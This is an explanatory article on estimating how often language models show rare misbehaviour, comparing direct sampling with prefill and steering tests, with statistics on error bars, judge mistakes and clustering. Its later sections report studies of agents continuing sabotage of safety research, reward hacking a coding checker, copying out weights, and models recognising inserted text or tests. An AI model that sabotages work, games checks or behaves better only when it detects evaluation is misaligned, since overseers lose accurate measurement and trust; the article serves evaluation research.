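# Resampling and rare-event estimation as alternatives to prefilling or steering a language model

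## What a forced test measures and what a natural rate is

Rare-event estimation for language models means measuring how often a model shows very rare behaviour, such as giving out a dangerous recipe once in a hundred thousand requests or, as an agent, quietly spoiling its own work once in a million runs. Developers and outside evaluators want to know this frequency before a model is released to the public. They could run the model and count, but the rarest behaviour takes more runs than most of them can pay for. Many evaluators therefore force the behaviour, either by writing the first words of the bad answer themselves and letting the model continue, or by altering the model's internal state to make the bad answer likely. Forcing produces plenty of examples to study but doesn't measure how often the behaviour occurs without it. Several other techniques, most of them older than language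 models, aim to estimate that frequency, including resampling, splitting, importance sampling and extrapolation. The reason a forced test can't supply the frequency is easiest to see from how a model produces text.

### Text as a chain of probabilities

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, use the phrase "So long and thanks for". In their illustration the next word is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. The software draws one word at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. After "all", the word "the" has probability 0.77. So the chance that the phrase continues "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77,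 or about 0.34. The same multiplication gives the probability of a whole output of $T$ tokens after a prompt $c$:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid c, x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Products like this shrink quickly as the answer gets longer. If each token in a 200-token answer has probability 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 7 in ten billion, which is why researchers usually add logarithms instead. Any particular long answer is therefore unlikely, but a behaviour is a huge set of answers with something in common, and its probability is the sum of theirs.

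A rollout is one complete run of a model on a prompt or task, and a trajectory is the full record of that run (reasoning, messages, tool calls and their results). Each token is drawn at random, so one prompt gives a distribution of trajectories. Two trajectories often differ only in wording, but *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) found many cases in GPT-3.5, now an old model, where a single token changed the result. On one trivia question, most sampled continuations ended in the correct answer, Robin Tunney, until the 34th token was in place, after which nearly all ended in a wrong one, Mia Sara. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a single trajectory is not enough to explain what a reasoning model does, and reruns the model from many points instead.

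A measured rate also depends on who or what decides whether a trajectory shows the behaviour. With thousands of trajectories, this judge is usually a classifier, most often another language model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) defines the risk of a query as the probability that the judge marks the model's response as harmful, and for its main benchmark sets the threshold at a score of 0.75 out of 1. Judges make mistakes, and when the behaviour is rare, the mistakes can outnumber the real cases. If the behaviour occurs once in a million rollouts and the judge wrongly flags one innocent rollout in 10,000, there are about a hundred false alarms for every real case.

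### The natural rate, and why a small one matters

The natural rate is the probability that the target model (the model under study, as it would be deployed) shows the behaviour, unforced, on a stated distribution of prompts. Even a tiny rate can matter if the model handles enough queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that evaluation sets hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If a behaviour has a natural rate of one in a million and a service handles a million queries a day, the expected count is one case a day. The chance of at least one case on a given day is $1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000}$, about 63%, and over a week it passes 99.9%. An evaluation of 1,000 queries would have a 0.1% chance of finding any. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes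 that an estimate that is too low hides a real failure, while one that is too high raises false alarms and sends auditors to the wrong place.

Angell and colleagues gave five fairly small open models 313 harmful requests without jailbreak wording. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave one answer to each, always choosing the most probable token. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. These rates may not hold for the largest current systems, which have had different safety training, but they show that a model that refuses a request once may comply with the same request in another sample.

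### Randomness in prompts, randomness in outputs

In deployment chance enters twice. Users supply one prompt rather than another, and the model then produces one output rather than another. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two with a standard identity, the law of total variance. For a score $A$ on question $x$ with random seed $\epsilon$:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A] = \operatorname{Var}_x\big[\operatorname{E}_\epsilon[A]\big] + \operatorname{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big]$$

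The term $\operatorname{Var}_x[\operatorname{E}_\epsilon[A]]$ is the variation between questions, which Wang calls data noise. The other term is the variation between repeated answers to the same question, or prediction noise. Averaging over more answers per question reduces only the prediction noise.

Two hypothetical models show why this matters. The first misbehaves on every prompt with probability 1 in 10,000. The second always misbehaves on one prompt in 10,000 and never on the rest. Their natural rates and total variances are equal. In the first model, all the variance is prediction noise, so an evaluator could find the behaviour by rerunning any prompt often enough. In the second, rerunning a prompt gives the same result every time, so the evaluator has to try new prompts. A user who retries a prompt after seeing misbehaviour will see it again every time with the second model, but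 rarely with the first.

Published methods sit at different places between these extremes. Wu and Hilton (2024) study small transformers that always output the most probable token, so all the randomness lies in the prompts, which they draw from a formally specified distribution. Angell and colleagues start from the other end: they fix a query and estimate how often the model's random outputs to it are harmful. Jones and colleagues join the two. They give each query $x_i$ an elicitation probability $p_i$, the share of sampled outputs that show the behaviour, and then ask how those probabilities spread over a population of queries. The chance that $n$ queries, with one output each, produce at least one case is

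$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$$

and this can grow large though every $p_i$ is small.

A rate therefore always belongs to a stated distribution of prompts and a stated distribution of outputs. Nobody can check the claim that a model does something once in 50,000 runs without knowing the sampling settings and whether the prompts were ordinary traffic or requests written to provoke the behaviour. Angell and colleagues sample at temperature 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities as they are. Macar and colleagues use a temperature of 0.7, which shifts probability towards the likelier tokens, and also cut off the least likely ones, so some rare outputs cannot occur at all. For ordinary benchmarks, NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* similarly distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions,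 and asks evaluators to state which one they are estimating, because the uncertainty differs.

### Forcing the behaviour

The most common way to force a behaviour is a prefill, which is text placed in the model's own turn that the model continues as if it had written it. In an example from Anthropic's API documentation, *Create a Message*, a user asks a multiple-choice question, the developer starts the reply with "The best answer is (", and the model continues from the bracket. Models that do not support prefill return an error. Safety researchers also prefill less benign text. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) insert text in the model's reasoning, in the first 25 or so words of its answer, or as a complete earlier turn in the conversation. They also show that some models can tell inserted text from their own, an ability they call prefill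 awareness.

Steering changes the model's activations (the numbers inside the network). In the version that Angell and colleagues use, the researcher runs the model on a set of safe examples and a set of unsafe ones, averages the activations at some layer for each set, and subtracts one average from the other to get a vector. Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model runs makes unsafe output more likely, and a larger multiple makes it even more likely.

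A forced-context evaluation puts a model into a state by prefilling or steering and records what it does next. The UK AI Security Institute's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports one alongside an unforced test, with quite different results. It describes 297 scenarios in which a model acts as a research agent inside an AI company. In the unforced version, the institute found no sabotage by any of the four Claude models it tested. The judge had flagged some cases, but human reviewers attributed them to judge error. In the forced version, a separate model generated trajectories in which an agent begins to sabotage the research, the institute cut these at various points, and the tested model took over. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4% and Opus 4.6 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. These figures are continuation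 rates, the share of runs in which a model carries on a behaviour that a prefill has begun.

### The opening and what follows it

Zero and 7% do not contradict each other, because they answer different questions, and one identity connects them. Fix a length, say the first 50 tokens of the output. Every rollout has exactly one opening of that length (a rollout that stops earlier counts as an opening of its own). So the openings do not overlap, together they cover everything, and the probability of a behaviour $B$ on prompt $c$ is a sum over all possible openings $z$:

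$$P(B \mid c) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid c)\; P(B \mid c, z)$$

For a given prompt, the probability of the behaviour is a sum over all possible openings. Each term is the probability that the model produces the opening, multiplied by the probability that the behaviour follows it. Averaging this sum over the stated distribution of prompts gives the natural rate. Bigelow and colleagues use the same decomposition for a single token, weighting the outcomes that follow each candidate token by that token's probability.

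A prefill test picks one opening, $z^*$, and measures $P(B \mid c, z^*)$. It leaves out $P(z^* \mid c)$, the probability that the model opens that way on its own, and every other opening. Suppose the model produces an incriminating opening with probability 1 in 100,000 and then goes on to the behaviour half the time. The prefill test gives 50%, but this opening adds only 0.00001 × 0.5, or 5 in a million, to the natural rate.

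No term in the sum is negative, so the natural rate on that prompt is at least 5 in a million, but it could be higher. Suppose the model also uses a bland opening in a tenth of all rollouts, and the behaviour follows that opening once in 10,000 times. That opening adds 10 in a million, twice as much as the incriminating one. An evaluator would be unlikely to think of prefilling it, and the behaviour would almost certainly not appear in a hundred runs from it.

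EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, measured both factors on a real model in a study of reward hacking, where a model passes a coding test by exploiting a flaw in the checker. The researchers inserted the start of a piece of exploit-minded reasoning, computed the probability that the model would generate that text itself, and counted how often an exploit followed. Early in training, five-word openings from their best method had an average log-probability of −15.8, about 1 in 7 million, and led to an exploit 4.1% of the time. If we treat these averages as one typical opening, it contributes about 6 in a billion to the natural exploit rate. Unforced sampling at the same stage produced roughly 3 exploits in 10,000 attempts, some 50,000 times as much, though that figure rests on a couple of observed exploits. Nearly all of the natural rate must therefore have come from other openings. With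 100 words of inserted reasoning, the exploit rate rose to 18.6%, but the log-probability fell to −145.9, around 1 in $10^{63}$, so the model would effectively never produce such an opening unforced.

Steering changes both the probabilities of a model's openings and the probabilities of what follows them, so the raw rate at which the steered model misbehaves is the natural rate of a different model.

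Continuation rates can still be useful. UK AISI acknowledges that its forced contexts may never arise in the real world and calls the evidence less direct, but it describes a case where they would arise, in which several models share a research environment and one takes over a trajectory that another began. The identity still holds in that case, but the probability of the opening becomes the rate at which the other model starts sabotage. UK AISI also suggests that a model that readily continues sabotage may be more likely to start it in situations the unforced tests did not cover, though it says the nature of this link remains unclear. The identity cannot settle this question, because a high continuation rate is compatible with any opening probability, including zero.

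### On-policy and off-policy

Researchers call text on-policy if the target model could plausibly have produced it at that point, and off-policy if not. Macar and colleagues count a sentence as off-policy if a person or another model wrote it, or even if the same model wrote it in a different context. Plausibility comes in degrees, and log-probability is one way to measure it. In EleutherAI's experiment, five-word openings written by Claude had a log-probability of −28.8 under the target model, compared with −15.8 for openings from the best method, which makes Claude's about 440,000 times less probable.

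The terms "on-policy" and "off-policy" need care with importance sampling, which may use steering even though it is often described as an alternative to it. Angell and colleagues draw their samples from a steered copy of the target model, so the samples are off-policy. They multiply each sample's judged score by an importance weight, which is the sample's probability under the target model divided by its probability under the steered one, and average the results to estimate how often the unsteered model misbehaves. That rate is an on-policy quantity, but the samples are still the steered model's text, so someone who reads them to learn what the target model's own failures look like may be reading failures that it would almost never produce.

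## Direct sampling and how many rollouts it needs

Direct sampling means running the unaltered target model on prompts from the stated distribution and counting how many rollouts show the behaviour. If $k$ of $n$ rollouts do, the estimate of the natural rate is $\hat{p} = k/n$. With a perfect judge, this estimate is unbiased: over many repetitions of the test, it would average to the true rate, however the model arrives at the behaviour. The evaluator needs no access to the model's weights or token probabilities, and every hit is an example of the model showing the behaviour without intervention. Researchers therefore check other methods against direct sampling on behaviours common enough for both to work. Its drawback is that it takes many rollouts.

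### Relative error

Suppose the rollouts are independent and each shows the behaviour with probability $p$. The number of hits then has a binomial distribution with mean $np$ and variance $np(1-p)$, so the standard error of $\hat{p}$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For rare behaviour this number means little until we compare it with the rate itself. A standard error of 0.01 percentage points sounds small, but if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 it is as large as the thing being measured. Dividing by $p$ gives the relative error:

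$$\frac{\operatorname{SE}(\hat{p})}{p} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

The relative error depends on $np$, the expected number of hits. It is 20% with 25 expected hits and 10% with 100. For a behaviour that occurs at a rate of 1 in 10,000, a 20% error takes 250,000 rollouts and a 10% error takes a million. A behaviour ten times rarer needs ten times as many rollouts for the same relative error.

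A relative error of 20% is still fairly loose. If 250,000 rollouts produce exactly 25 hits, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.65 to 1.5 in 10,000. This is an exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval, calculated directly from the binomial distribution. The common approximation, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable when hits are few. After one hit in 10,000 rollouts, its lower limit is below zero, while the exact interval runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the approximation for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points, but even 10,000 can be too few when the behaviour is rare.

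Angell and colleagues give an interval of this type in a footnote, for ten hits in 10,000 samples, an estimated rate of 1 in 1,000. They print the upper limit as $1.8 \times 10^{-4}$, which must be a misprint because it is lower than the estimate. Recomputing the interval gives $4.8 \times 10^{-4}$ to $1.8 \times 10^{-3}$, so the true rate could be anywhere from about half to nearly twice the estimate.

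### When nothing turns up

If each rollout has probability $p$ of a hit, the chance that $n$ independent rollouts contain none is $(1-p)^n$. When $p$ is 1 in 10,000, an evaluator who runs 10,000 rollouts expects one hit but has a 37% chance of seeing none. With 30,000 rollouts, the chance of at least one hit rises to 95%.

The same expression gives an upper limit on the rate after a clean result. The limit $u$ is the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

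$$(1-u)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three and use it for drug trials in which no patient has a given side effect. Zero hits in 10,000 rollouts gives an upper limit of 3 in 10,000. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to eight widely used evaluation suites, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts. Zero hits on that suite gives an upper limit of about 1 in 700. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the suite would still produce no hits 81% of the time.

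The 95% means that, over many tests of a fixed size, limits calculated in this way lie above the true rate at least 95% of the time. The probability that this model's rate is below the limit need not be 95%, because it also depends on what the evaluator believed beforehand. A clean result can shift those beliefs only a little when the candidate rates are close together. The probability that 10,000 rollouts are all clean is 37% if the rate is 1 in 10,000 and 61% if it is 1 in 20,000, so such a result hardly distinguishes the two. Kaur calculates that it takes 46,049 clean trials to shift the odds between these rates by a factor of ten.

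The evaluator also has to fix $n$ in advance. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which derives the same limit for false alarms in detectors of AI-written text, notes that a test whose stopping point depends on its results needs a different, sequential method. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000, and an evaluator stops at the first hit and reports one divided by the number of rollouts. The reported rate will be about nine times too high on average, because an occasional early hit produces a huge estimate.

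### Comparing two models, and the cost in tokens

Developers often want to know whether a new model misbehaves more than the old one. The power of a comparison is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula for the number of questions, which for two independent sets of single rollouts reduces to

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

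For 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate in a two-sided test, the $z$ terms are 0.84 and 1.96, respectively. Distinguishing a rate of 1 in 10,000 from 2 in 10,000 then takes about 235,000 rollouts per model. The expected counts are about 24 hits from one model and 47 from the other, a gap of 2.8 times its standard error. In Miller's example, detecting a difference of three percentage points on an ordinary benchmark takes 969 questions. Running both models on the same prompts can reduce the number needed, but only to the extent that they tend to fail on the same prompts.

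Whether this is practical depends on rollout length. The table uses 300 generated tokens for a short chat answer and 100,000 for a long agent task. Both are round figures for illustration, and real tasks vary widely.

| Aim, at a rate of 1 in 10,000 | Rollouts | Tokens, chat answers | Tokens, agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% chance of at least one hit | 10,000 | 3 million | 1 billion |
| 95% chance of at least one hit | 30,000 | 9 million | 3 billion |
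| 20% relative error | 250,000 | 75 million | 25 billion |
| Telling it from 2 in 10,000 with 80% power | 470,000 (both models) | 141 million | 47 billion |

At an assumed price of $10 per million generated tokens, reaching a relative error of 20% costs $750 for the chat answers and $250,000 for the agent tasks. For a rate of one in a million, the agent tasks would cost $25 million. The actual cost is higher because the judge has to read every rollout and an agent rereads its growing transcript. Direct sampling is practical for short answers at rates down to about 1 in 10,000, and often lower, but for long agent tasks it becomes expensive at much higher rates.

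Direct sampling can take a lot of compute even for chat answers. Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 outputs from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, for each of 10,000 queries, and up to 500 where hits were scarce. They say repeated sampling may take too much compute for their forecasting method.

### Judge errors at low rates

So far the judge has made no mistakes. Let $r$ be its recall, the share of real cases it flags, and $f$ its false-positive rate, the share of innocent rollouts it flags. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to prohibited content, where the same problem arises. The flagged rate is

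$$p_{\text{flag}} = r\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

When $p$ is tiny, nearly every rollout lacks the behavior, so the raw rate depends mostly on $f$. Suppose the true rate is 0.01% and a judge catches every real case but also flags 0.1% of the other rollouts. In 250,000 rollouts, it flags about 25 real cases and 250 false ones, so about nine in ten flags are false and the raw rate is eleven times too high.

One remedy is to solve the equation for $p$, which gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, $(p_{\text{flag}} - f)/(r - f)$, but it doesn't help much at these rates. Even if the evaluator knew $f$ exactly, chance variation in the 275 flags is about 17, so the corrected count would be 25 plus or minus 17, a relative error of 66% instead of 20%. In practice the evaluator must also estimate $f$, and keeping the error in that estimate to a fifth of $p$ would take about 2.5 million rollouts already known to be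 innocent. Comparisons between models can also be biased, because the judge may err more often on one model's writing style than on another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore recommends that evaluators justify any calibration they share across models.

A better remedy is to check the flags, since a person can read 275 rollouts but not 250,000. Pinterest sends the flagged items that most affect an unexpected rise to expert reviewers before accepting the rise as real. Dobi and colleagues say the false positives are rarely harmless content and usually fall close to the policy line, so reviewers need a written definition of the behaviour or the count will depend on who reads the rollouts.

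A second language model can do some of this work. If it wrongly confirmed only 1% of the false flags, two or three would remain. But two models may misread the same passage in the same way, so the evaluator has to measure the second judge's error rate on rollouts that the first judge wrongly flagged, not on ordinary innocent text. For some agent tasks, a program can confirm certain violations from the record of the agent's actions. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within their authorised scope, reports the rate of these mechanically verified violations as a lower bound and gives a separate figure that adds the judge's flags.

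Confirmation cannot recover the cases that the first judge missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that caught roughly a fifth of the defect patterns in agents that carry out transactions for users. On one dataset the judge flagged nothing, and no correction can turn zero flags into an estimate. Zero flags in $n$ rollouts give an upper limit on the behaviour's rate only if the evaluator knows the judge's recall, and at 20% recall that limit is $15/n$ instead of $3/n$. Measuring recall takes real cases, which are hard to get when the behaviour is rare. Forced rollouts could provide cases, but a judge that spots a prefilled failure may still miss the subtler ones that the model produces unforced.

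### Runs that share a prompt

The formulas above also require rollouts to be independent. When estimating a rate across many prompts, rollouts from the same prompt are not independent, because a prompt that produces the behaviour once is more likely to do so again. Miller warns that treating repeated answers to one question as answers to separate questions gives the wrong standard error. In a related case, where groups of benchmark questions were about the same passage, the correct standard errors were up to three times as large as those calculated by assuming independence.

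A standard correction is to divide $n$ by the design effect, $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of rollouts per prompt and $\rho$ is the correlation between rollouts that share a prompt. The result is the effective sample size. Suppose an evaluator runs each of 1,000 prompts 250 times, for a total of 250,000 rollouts. If $\rho$ is only 0.01, the design effect is about 3.5, the effective sample size is about 72,000, and the relative error at a rate of 1 in 10,000 rises from 20% to 37%. If $\rho$ is 1, as for the earlier hypothetical model whose failures depend only on the prompt, the effective sample size is 1,000, and there is a 90% chance of seeing no failures.

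When no rollout shows the behavior, applying the rule of three to the number of independently drawn prompts gives a safe upper limit on its rate. In this example the limit is 3 in 1,000, however many times each prompt was run. This limit may be far too cautious, but it holds for any value of $\rho$.

For a fixed number of rollouts, one run on each of many prompts gives the most precise estimate of the natural rate. New prompts can come from recorded deployment conversations, among other sources. When new prompts are hard to make, as with elaborate agent environments, running each one repeatedly is a reasonable substitute up to a point. With $\rho$ at 0.01, about 100 runs per prompt bring the noise from repeated answers down to the level of the noise from the choice of prompts, and further runs add little precision. Lowering the temperature would also reduce the noise between answers, but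 Miller advises against it because it changes the model's behaviour and therefore the rate.

Published reports can leave the unit of counting unclear. Kaur discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early model, which reports harmful responses in four cases out of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in total, but each of the four cases is a prompt. Readers can therefore calculate a rate per prompt, with a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%, but not the rate per response, which is closer to what users would encounter. Kaur similarly counts a hundred probes by an expert human attacker as one trial if the attacker adapts each probe to the last reply.

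### Ten thousand answers to each request

In the repeated-sampling experiment introduced earlier, Angell and colleagues used direct sampling, drawing 10,000 answers to each of the 313 harmful requests, or over 3 million per model. For each of the five models, the table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer, first with a single greedy (most-probable-token) answer and then with 10,000 random samples.

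| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The greedy column is based on very few cases, since 1.6% of 313 requests is five and 0.3% is one. The 10,000-sample column counts a request that produces harm once in 10,000 answers the same as one that produces it half the time, so it doesn't measure how often harmful answers occur. A request with no harmful answer in 10,000 could still have a harmful-answer rate of up to 3 in 10,000.

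Counting requests with at least one hit is also very sensitive to false positives. If the judge wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000, about 63% of requests would have a hit through judge error alone. In the Olmo result, 17.9% of requests had a hit, so if false flags were spread evenly over the requests, the judge's false-positive rate on that model's answers could not be much above 2 in 100,000. The judge may do worse on other models' answers. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), which sampled 100 answers to each of 50 requests, found that some high-scoring answers were incoherent and merely contained words from the request.

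The number of samples changed which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tie on greedy answers. In a smaller test with 100 requests and 100 samples per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the requests and Qwen to 17%. Llama looked worse by 10,000 samples per request, and Angell and colleagues place the change at around 1,000. A hundred samples mostly reveal requests with a harmful-answer probability of about 1% or more, while 10,000 reveal many with a probability of around 1 in 10,000. Qwen seems to have more requests in the higher range, and Llama more in the lower one. Llama may well be safer for users who ask once, because their risk depends on the average probability, which is determined mostly by the higher range. Someone who retries thousands of times would get harmful answers to fewer of the requests from Qwen.

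## What prefills and steering distort, and how to measure it

At the prices assumed earlier, direct sampling would cost about $100 million to collect 100 examples of something an agent does once in a million long tasks. If an evaluator instead writes the start of the behaviour into the transcript, 100 continuations cost roughly as much as 100 ordinary replies. For the rarest agent behaviours, forcing the behaviour may be the only affordable way to observe it.

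Developers can also use forcing to study what a model does once the behaviour has begun. If an agent might misbehave once in a million tasks, its developer would want to know whether it would then stop at the next step or continue for hours. Malicious users can also prefill some deployed models, through any API that accepts prefills. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research that found such attacks effective against many models, both open and commercial. A rate measured with prefills is close to what a developer needs to assess this threat, provided the evaluator's prefills resemble the attackers'.

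### Tests that start in the middle

One part of the UK AI Security Institute's sabotage evaluation was a misalignment-continuation test, in which a model continues a transcript where it has apparently begun to misbehave. Three of the four Claude models sometimes continued the sabotage, but none started it without such a transcript.

The unforced half of such an evaluation can also make misbehaviour more likely by changing the situation instead of the model's own text. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes research-sabotage scenarios that vary the purpose of the research, the method, whether the work would change the tested model or another one, and whether a user is present. An evaluator can compare versions of a task that differ in one of these respects to see whether, for example, a threat to the model makes sabotage more common. The higher rate would still be a natural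 one, though for an unusual distribution of prompts.

Wang and colleagues built a continuation test from 500 synthetic transcripts of agents that copy out their own weights, sabotage research or access data without permission. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the transcripts, and Claude Sonnet 4 reviewed them and sent unrealistic ones back for revision. The researchers cut each transcript just before one of the later messages that showed misbehaviour, gave the tested model the preceding messages, and collected one reply. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the model continued the misbehaviour in its reply and whether it admitted that anything had gone wrong.

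Claude 3 Haiku, an old model, continued the sabotage about 42% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 24%, Claude Haiku 4.5 about 8% and GPT-5.2 about 6%. Release date predicted these rates better than size did. Models that stopped usually did so without comment. Claude Opus 4.5 acknowledged the earlier misbehaviour in about 48% of its replies, but most models acknowledged it in fewer than 10%. The test covers only one reply, so a model that stops could still return to the sabotage later.

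Wang and colleagues list four possible causes of the lower continuation rates in newer models. These models may be more inclined to return to good behaviour, which is what the test is meant to measure, or better at recognising that the earlier actions were wrong. They may also be better at spotting a prefill or a test, either of which would improve the score without any change in how the model behaves in deployment.

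### Two ways to misread the result

The simplest mistake is to treat how often a model continues a prefilled behavior as how often the behavior occurs naturally, which can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose model A starts sabotage once in 1,000 tasks and continues it 5% of the time, while model B starts it once in a million tasks and continues it half the time. B looks ten times worse in a continuation test, but without a prefill it starts and continues sabotage in only 5 tasks in 10 million, a hundredth of A's rate.

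A different error can affect evaluators who want only the conditional rate. It arises because inserted text is usually off-policy. Let $Z$ be the set of openings in which the target model, running unforced on prompt $c$, begins the behaviour. The probability that it then carries the behaviour through is

$$P(B \mid c, Z) = \frac{\sum_{z \in Z} P(z \mid c)\,P(B \mid c, z)}{\sum_{z \in Z} P(z \mid c)}$$

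This is an average over the openings the model itself would write, weighted by how likely each one is. A prefill test uses a single opening, usually written by a person or another model, which may have almost no weight in this average. If the model abandons prefilled text more readily than its own, the test's estimate is too low. The estimate might be too high if the prefill is more blatant or further advanced than anything the model would write and so makes it more likely to continue.

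A language model computes the same probabilities from the same tokens whether it generated them or an evaluator inserted them. It can therefore recognise a prefill only from the tokens themselves, through their style, their content or the formatting around them. Replacing a single sentence of the model's reasoning by hand raises the same problem on a smaller scale, because the model may recognise that the new sentence is not its own. Resampling the sentence from the model avoids this.

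### The preference benchmark

If a model refuses to continue a plan for sabotage, it may have detected that it did not write the plan, or it may refuse sabotage regardless of who wrote the plan. To separate these explanations, Wang and colleagues tested preferences that nobody has a strong reason to train into a model, such as the choice between indie and blockbuster games. GPT-5 wrote 3,000 questions about such preferences, and about half remained after the researchers removed duplicates. They asked each model each remaining question in seven wordings and kept the question for that model only if it chose the same option every time. This left 652 questions for Claude Opus 4.5.

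They then inserted text arguing for or against the model's usual choice. They placed it in the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer, or in a complete, fabricated earlier reply, after which the user asked for a final choice.

The study measured two outcomes. Resistance means that the model's final answer differs from the position in the inserted text. Detection means that the model answers yes when asked afterwards, with no chance to reason first, whether any of its earlier text was inserted. Detection is scored by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of tampered transcripts that the model flags and the share of untouched transcripts that it correctly identifies as its own. Random guessing would score 50%.

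When the inserted reasoning argued against its preference, Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 48.6% of the time and detected the tampering with a balanced accuracy of 67.6%. Since it flagged none of its own untouched text, this accuracy corresponds to catching about 35% of the tampered transcripts. It caught a similar share of inserted answer openings but only 9% of fabricated earlier turns. Four of the eight models tested, including Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek V3, detected almost nothing.

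Opus's figures understate its full ability. In a follow-up comparison, letting it reason before answering the detection question raised its balanced accuracy on inserted reasoning from 72% to 96%. Warning it in advance about possible prefills raised its resistance by 17 to 45 percentage points, depending on where the prefill was placed. The warning also caused some false alarms. In the test with fabricated earlier turns, Opus moved away from its own earlier answer in 12% of the untouched transcripts, up from 1% without the warning.

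The test method may have made some prefills easier to detect. The researchers could not write into the hidden reasoning of commercial models, so they put the inserted reasoning in a visible block marked as thinking. Of Opus's explanations for flagging inserted reasoning, 97% mentioned odd structure, mostly this visible block, which Opus rarely produces for casual questions. Some of Opus's answers without a prefill in the published examples also contain such a block, so it can't be the whole explanation. Still, detection might be lower if evaluators could prefill the real reasoning channel.

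### Detection and resistance come apart

Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.08) between spotting a prefill and resisting it across models and conditions. With inserted answer openings, Opus flagged the text but followed it in 28% of cases, and resisted it without flagging it in 12%. With fabricated earlier turns, it flagged the text but followed it in 4% of cases, and resisted it without flagging it in 28%.

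Detection and resistance also depend on different features of the text. When another model rephrased a prefill in its own style without changing the argument, the odds of detection rose almost fivefold for Opus and about 23-fold for Claude Haiku 4.5. The rephrasing had essentially no effect on resistance, which depended mainly on whether the text argued against the model's preference. For Opus, such an argument multiplied the odds of resistance by about 32.

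This makes resistance hard to interpret. A model with a steady preference for indie games may drift back to it whether the model or someone else wrote the preceding sentences. In that case, the recovery is real model behaviour and should count towards the conditional rate. A model can also resist most prefills while showing little sign of having recognised them. In a further experiment with 331 ethical and safety-related questions, Opus's resistance to inserted reasoning rose to 86.8%, while its detection fell to 52.7%, close to guessing. When it objected, it called the question loaded or described the inserted text as its own mistake.

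The model also resisted prefills more strongly on questions that it had answered more consistently beforehand, while detection stayed about the same. If a behaviour has a natural rate of one in a million, the model avoids it extremely consistently. If the pattern extends that far, the model will resist prefills most strongly on the rare behaviours for which evaluators particularly need them.

### Agent transcripts and the missing control

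Because the preference questions are very different from sabotage, Wang and colleagues also tested for prefill recognition in the continuation test with misaligned agents. They asked the model, after its reply, whether the earlier messages were its own. Claude Opus 4.5 answered no for 88% of the transcripts. If it also behaves better when it recognises a prefill, its low continuation rate could lead a developer to overestimate its alignment.

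However, the test has no false-positive rate, because nobody had transcripts of Opus itself doing such things unforced. Suppose that Opus recognises a share $D$ of the prefills, and disowns a share $f$ of the remaining transcripts for some other reason, such as the bad behaviour in them. Then

$$0.88 = D + (1-D)f \quad\Rightarrow\quad D = \frac{0.88-f}{1-f}$$

The model recognises 88% if $f$ is zero, but only 40% if $f$ is 80%. A high $f$ is quite possible, because on transcripts of ordinary software tasks, which did have a control, Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work.

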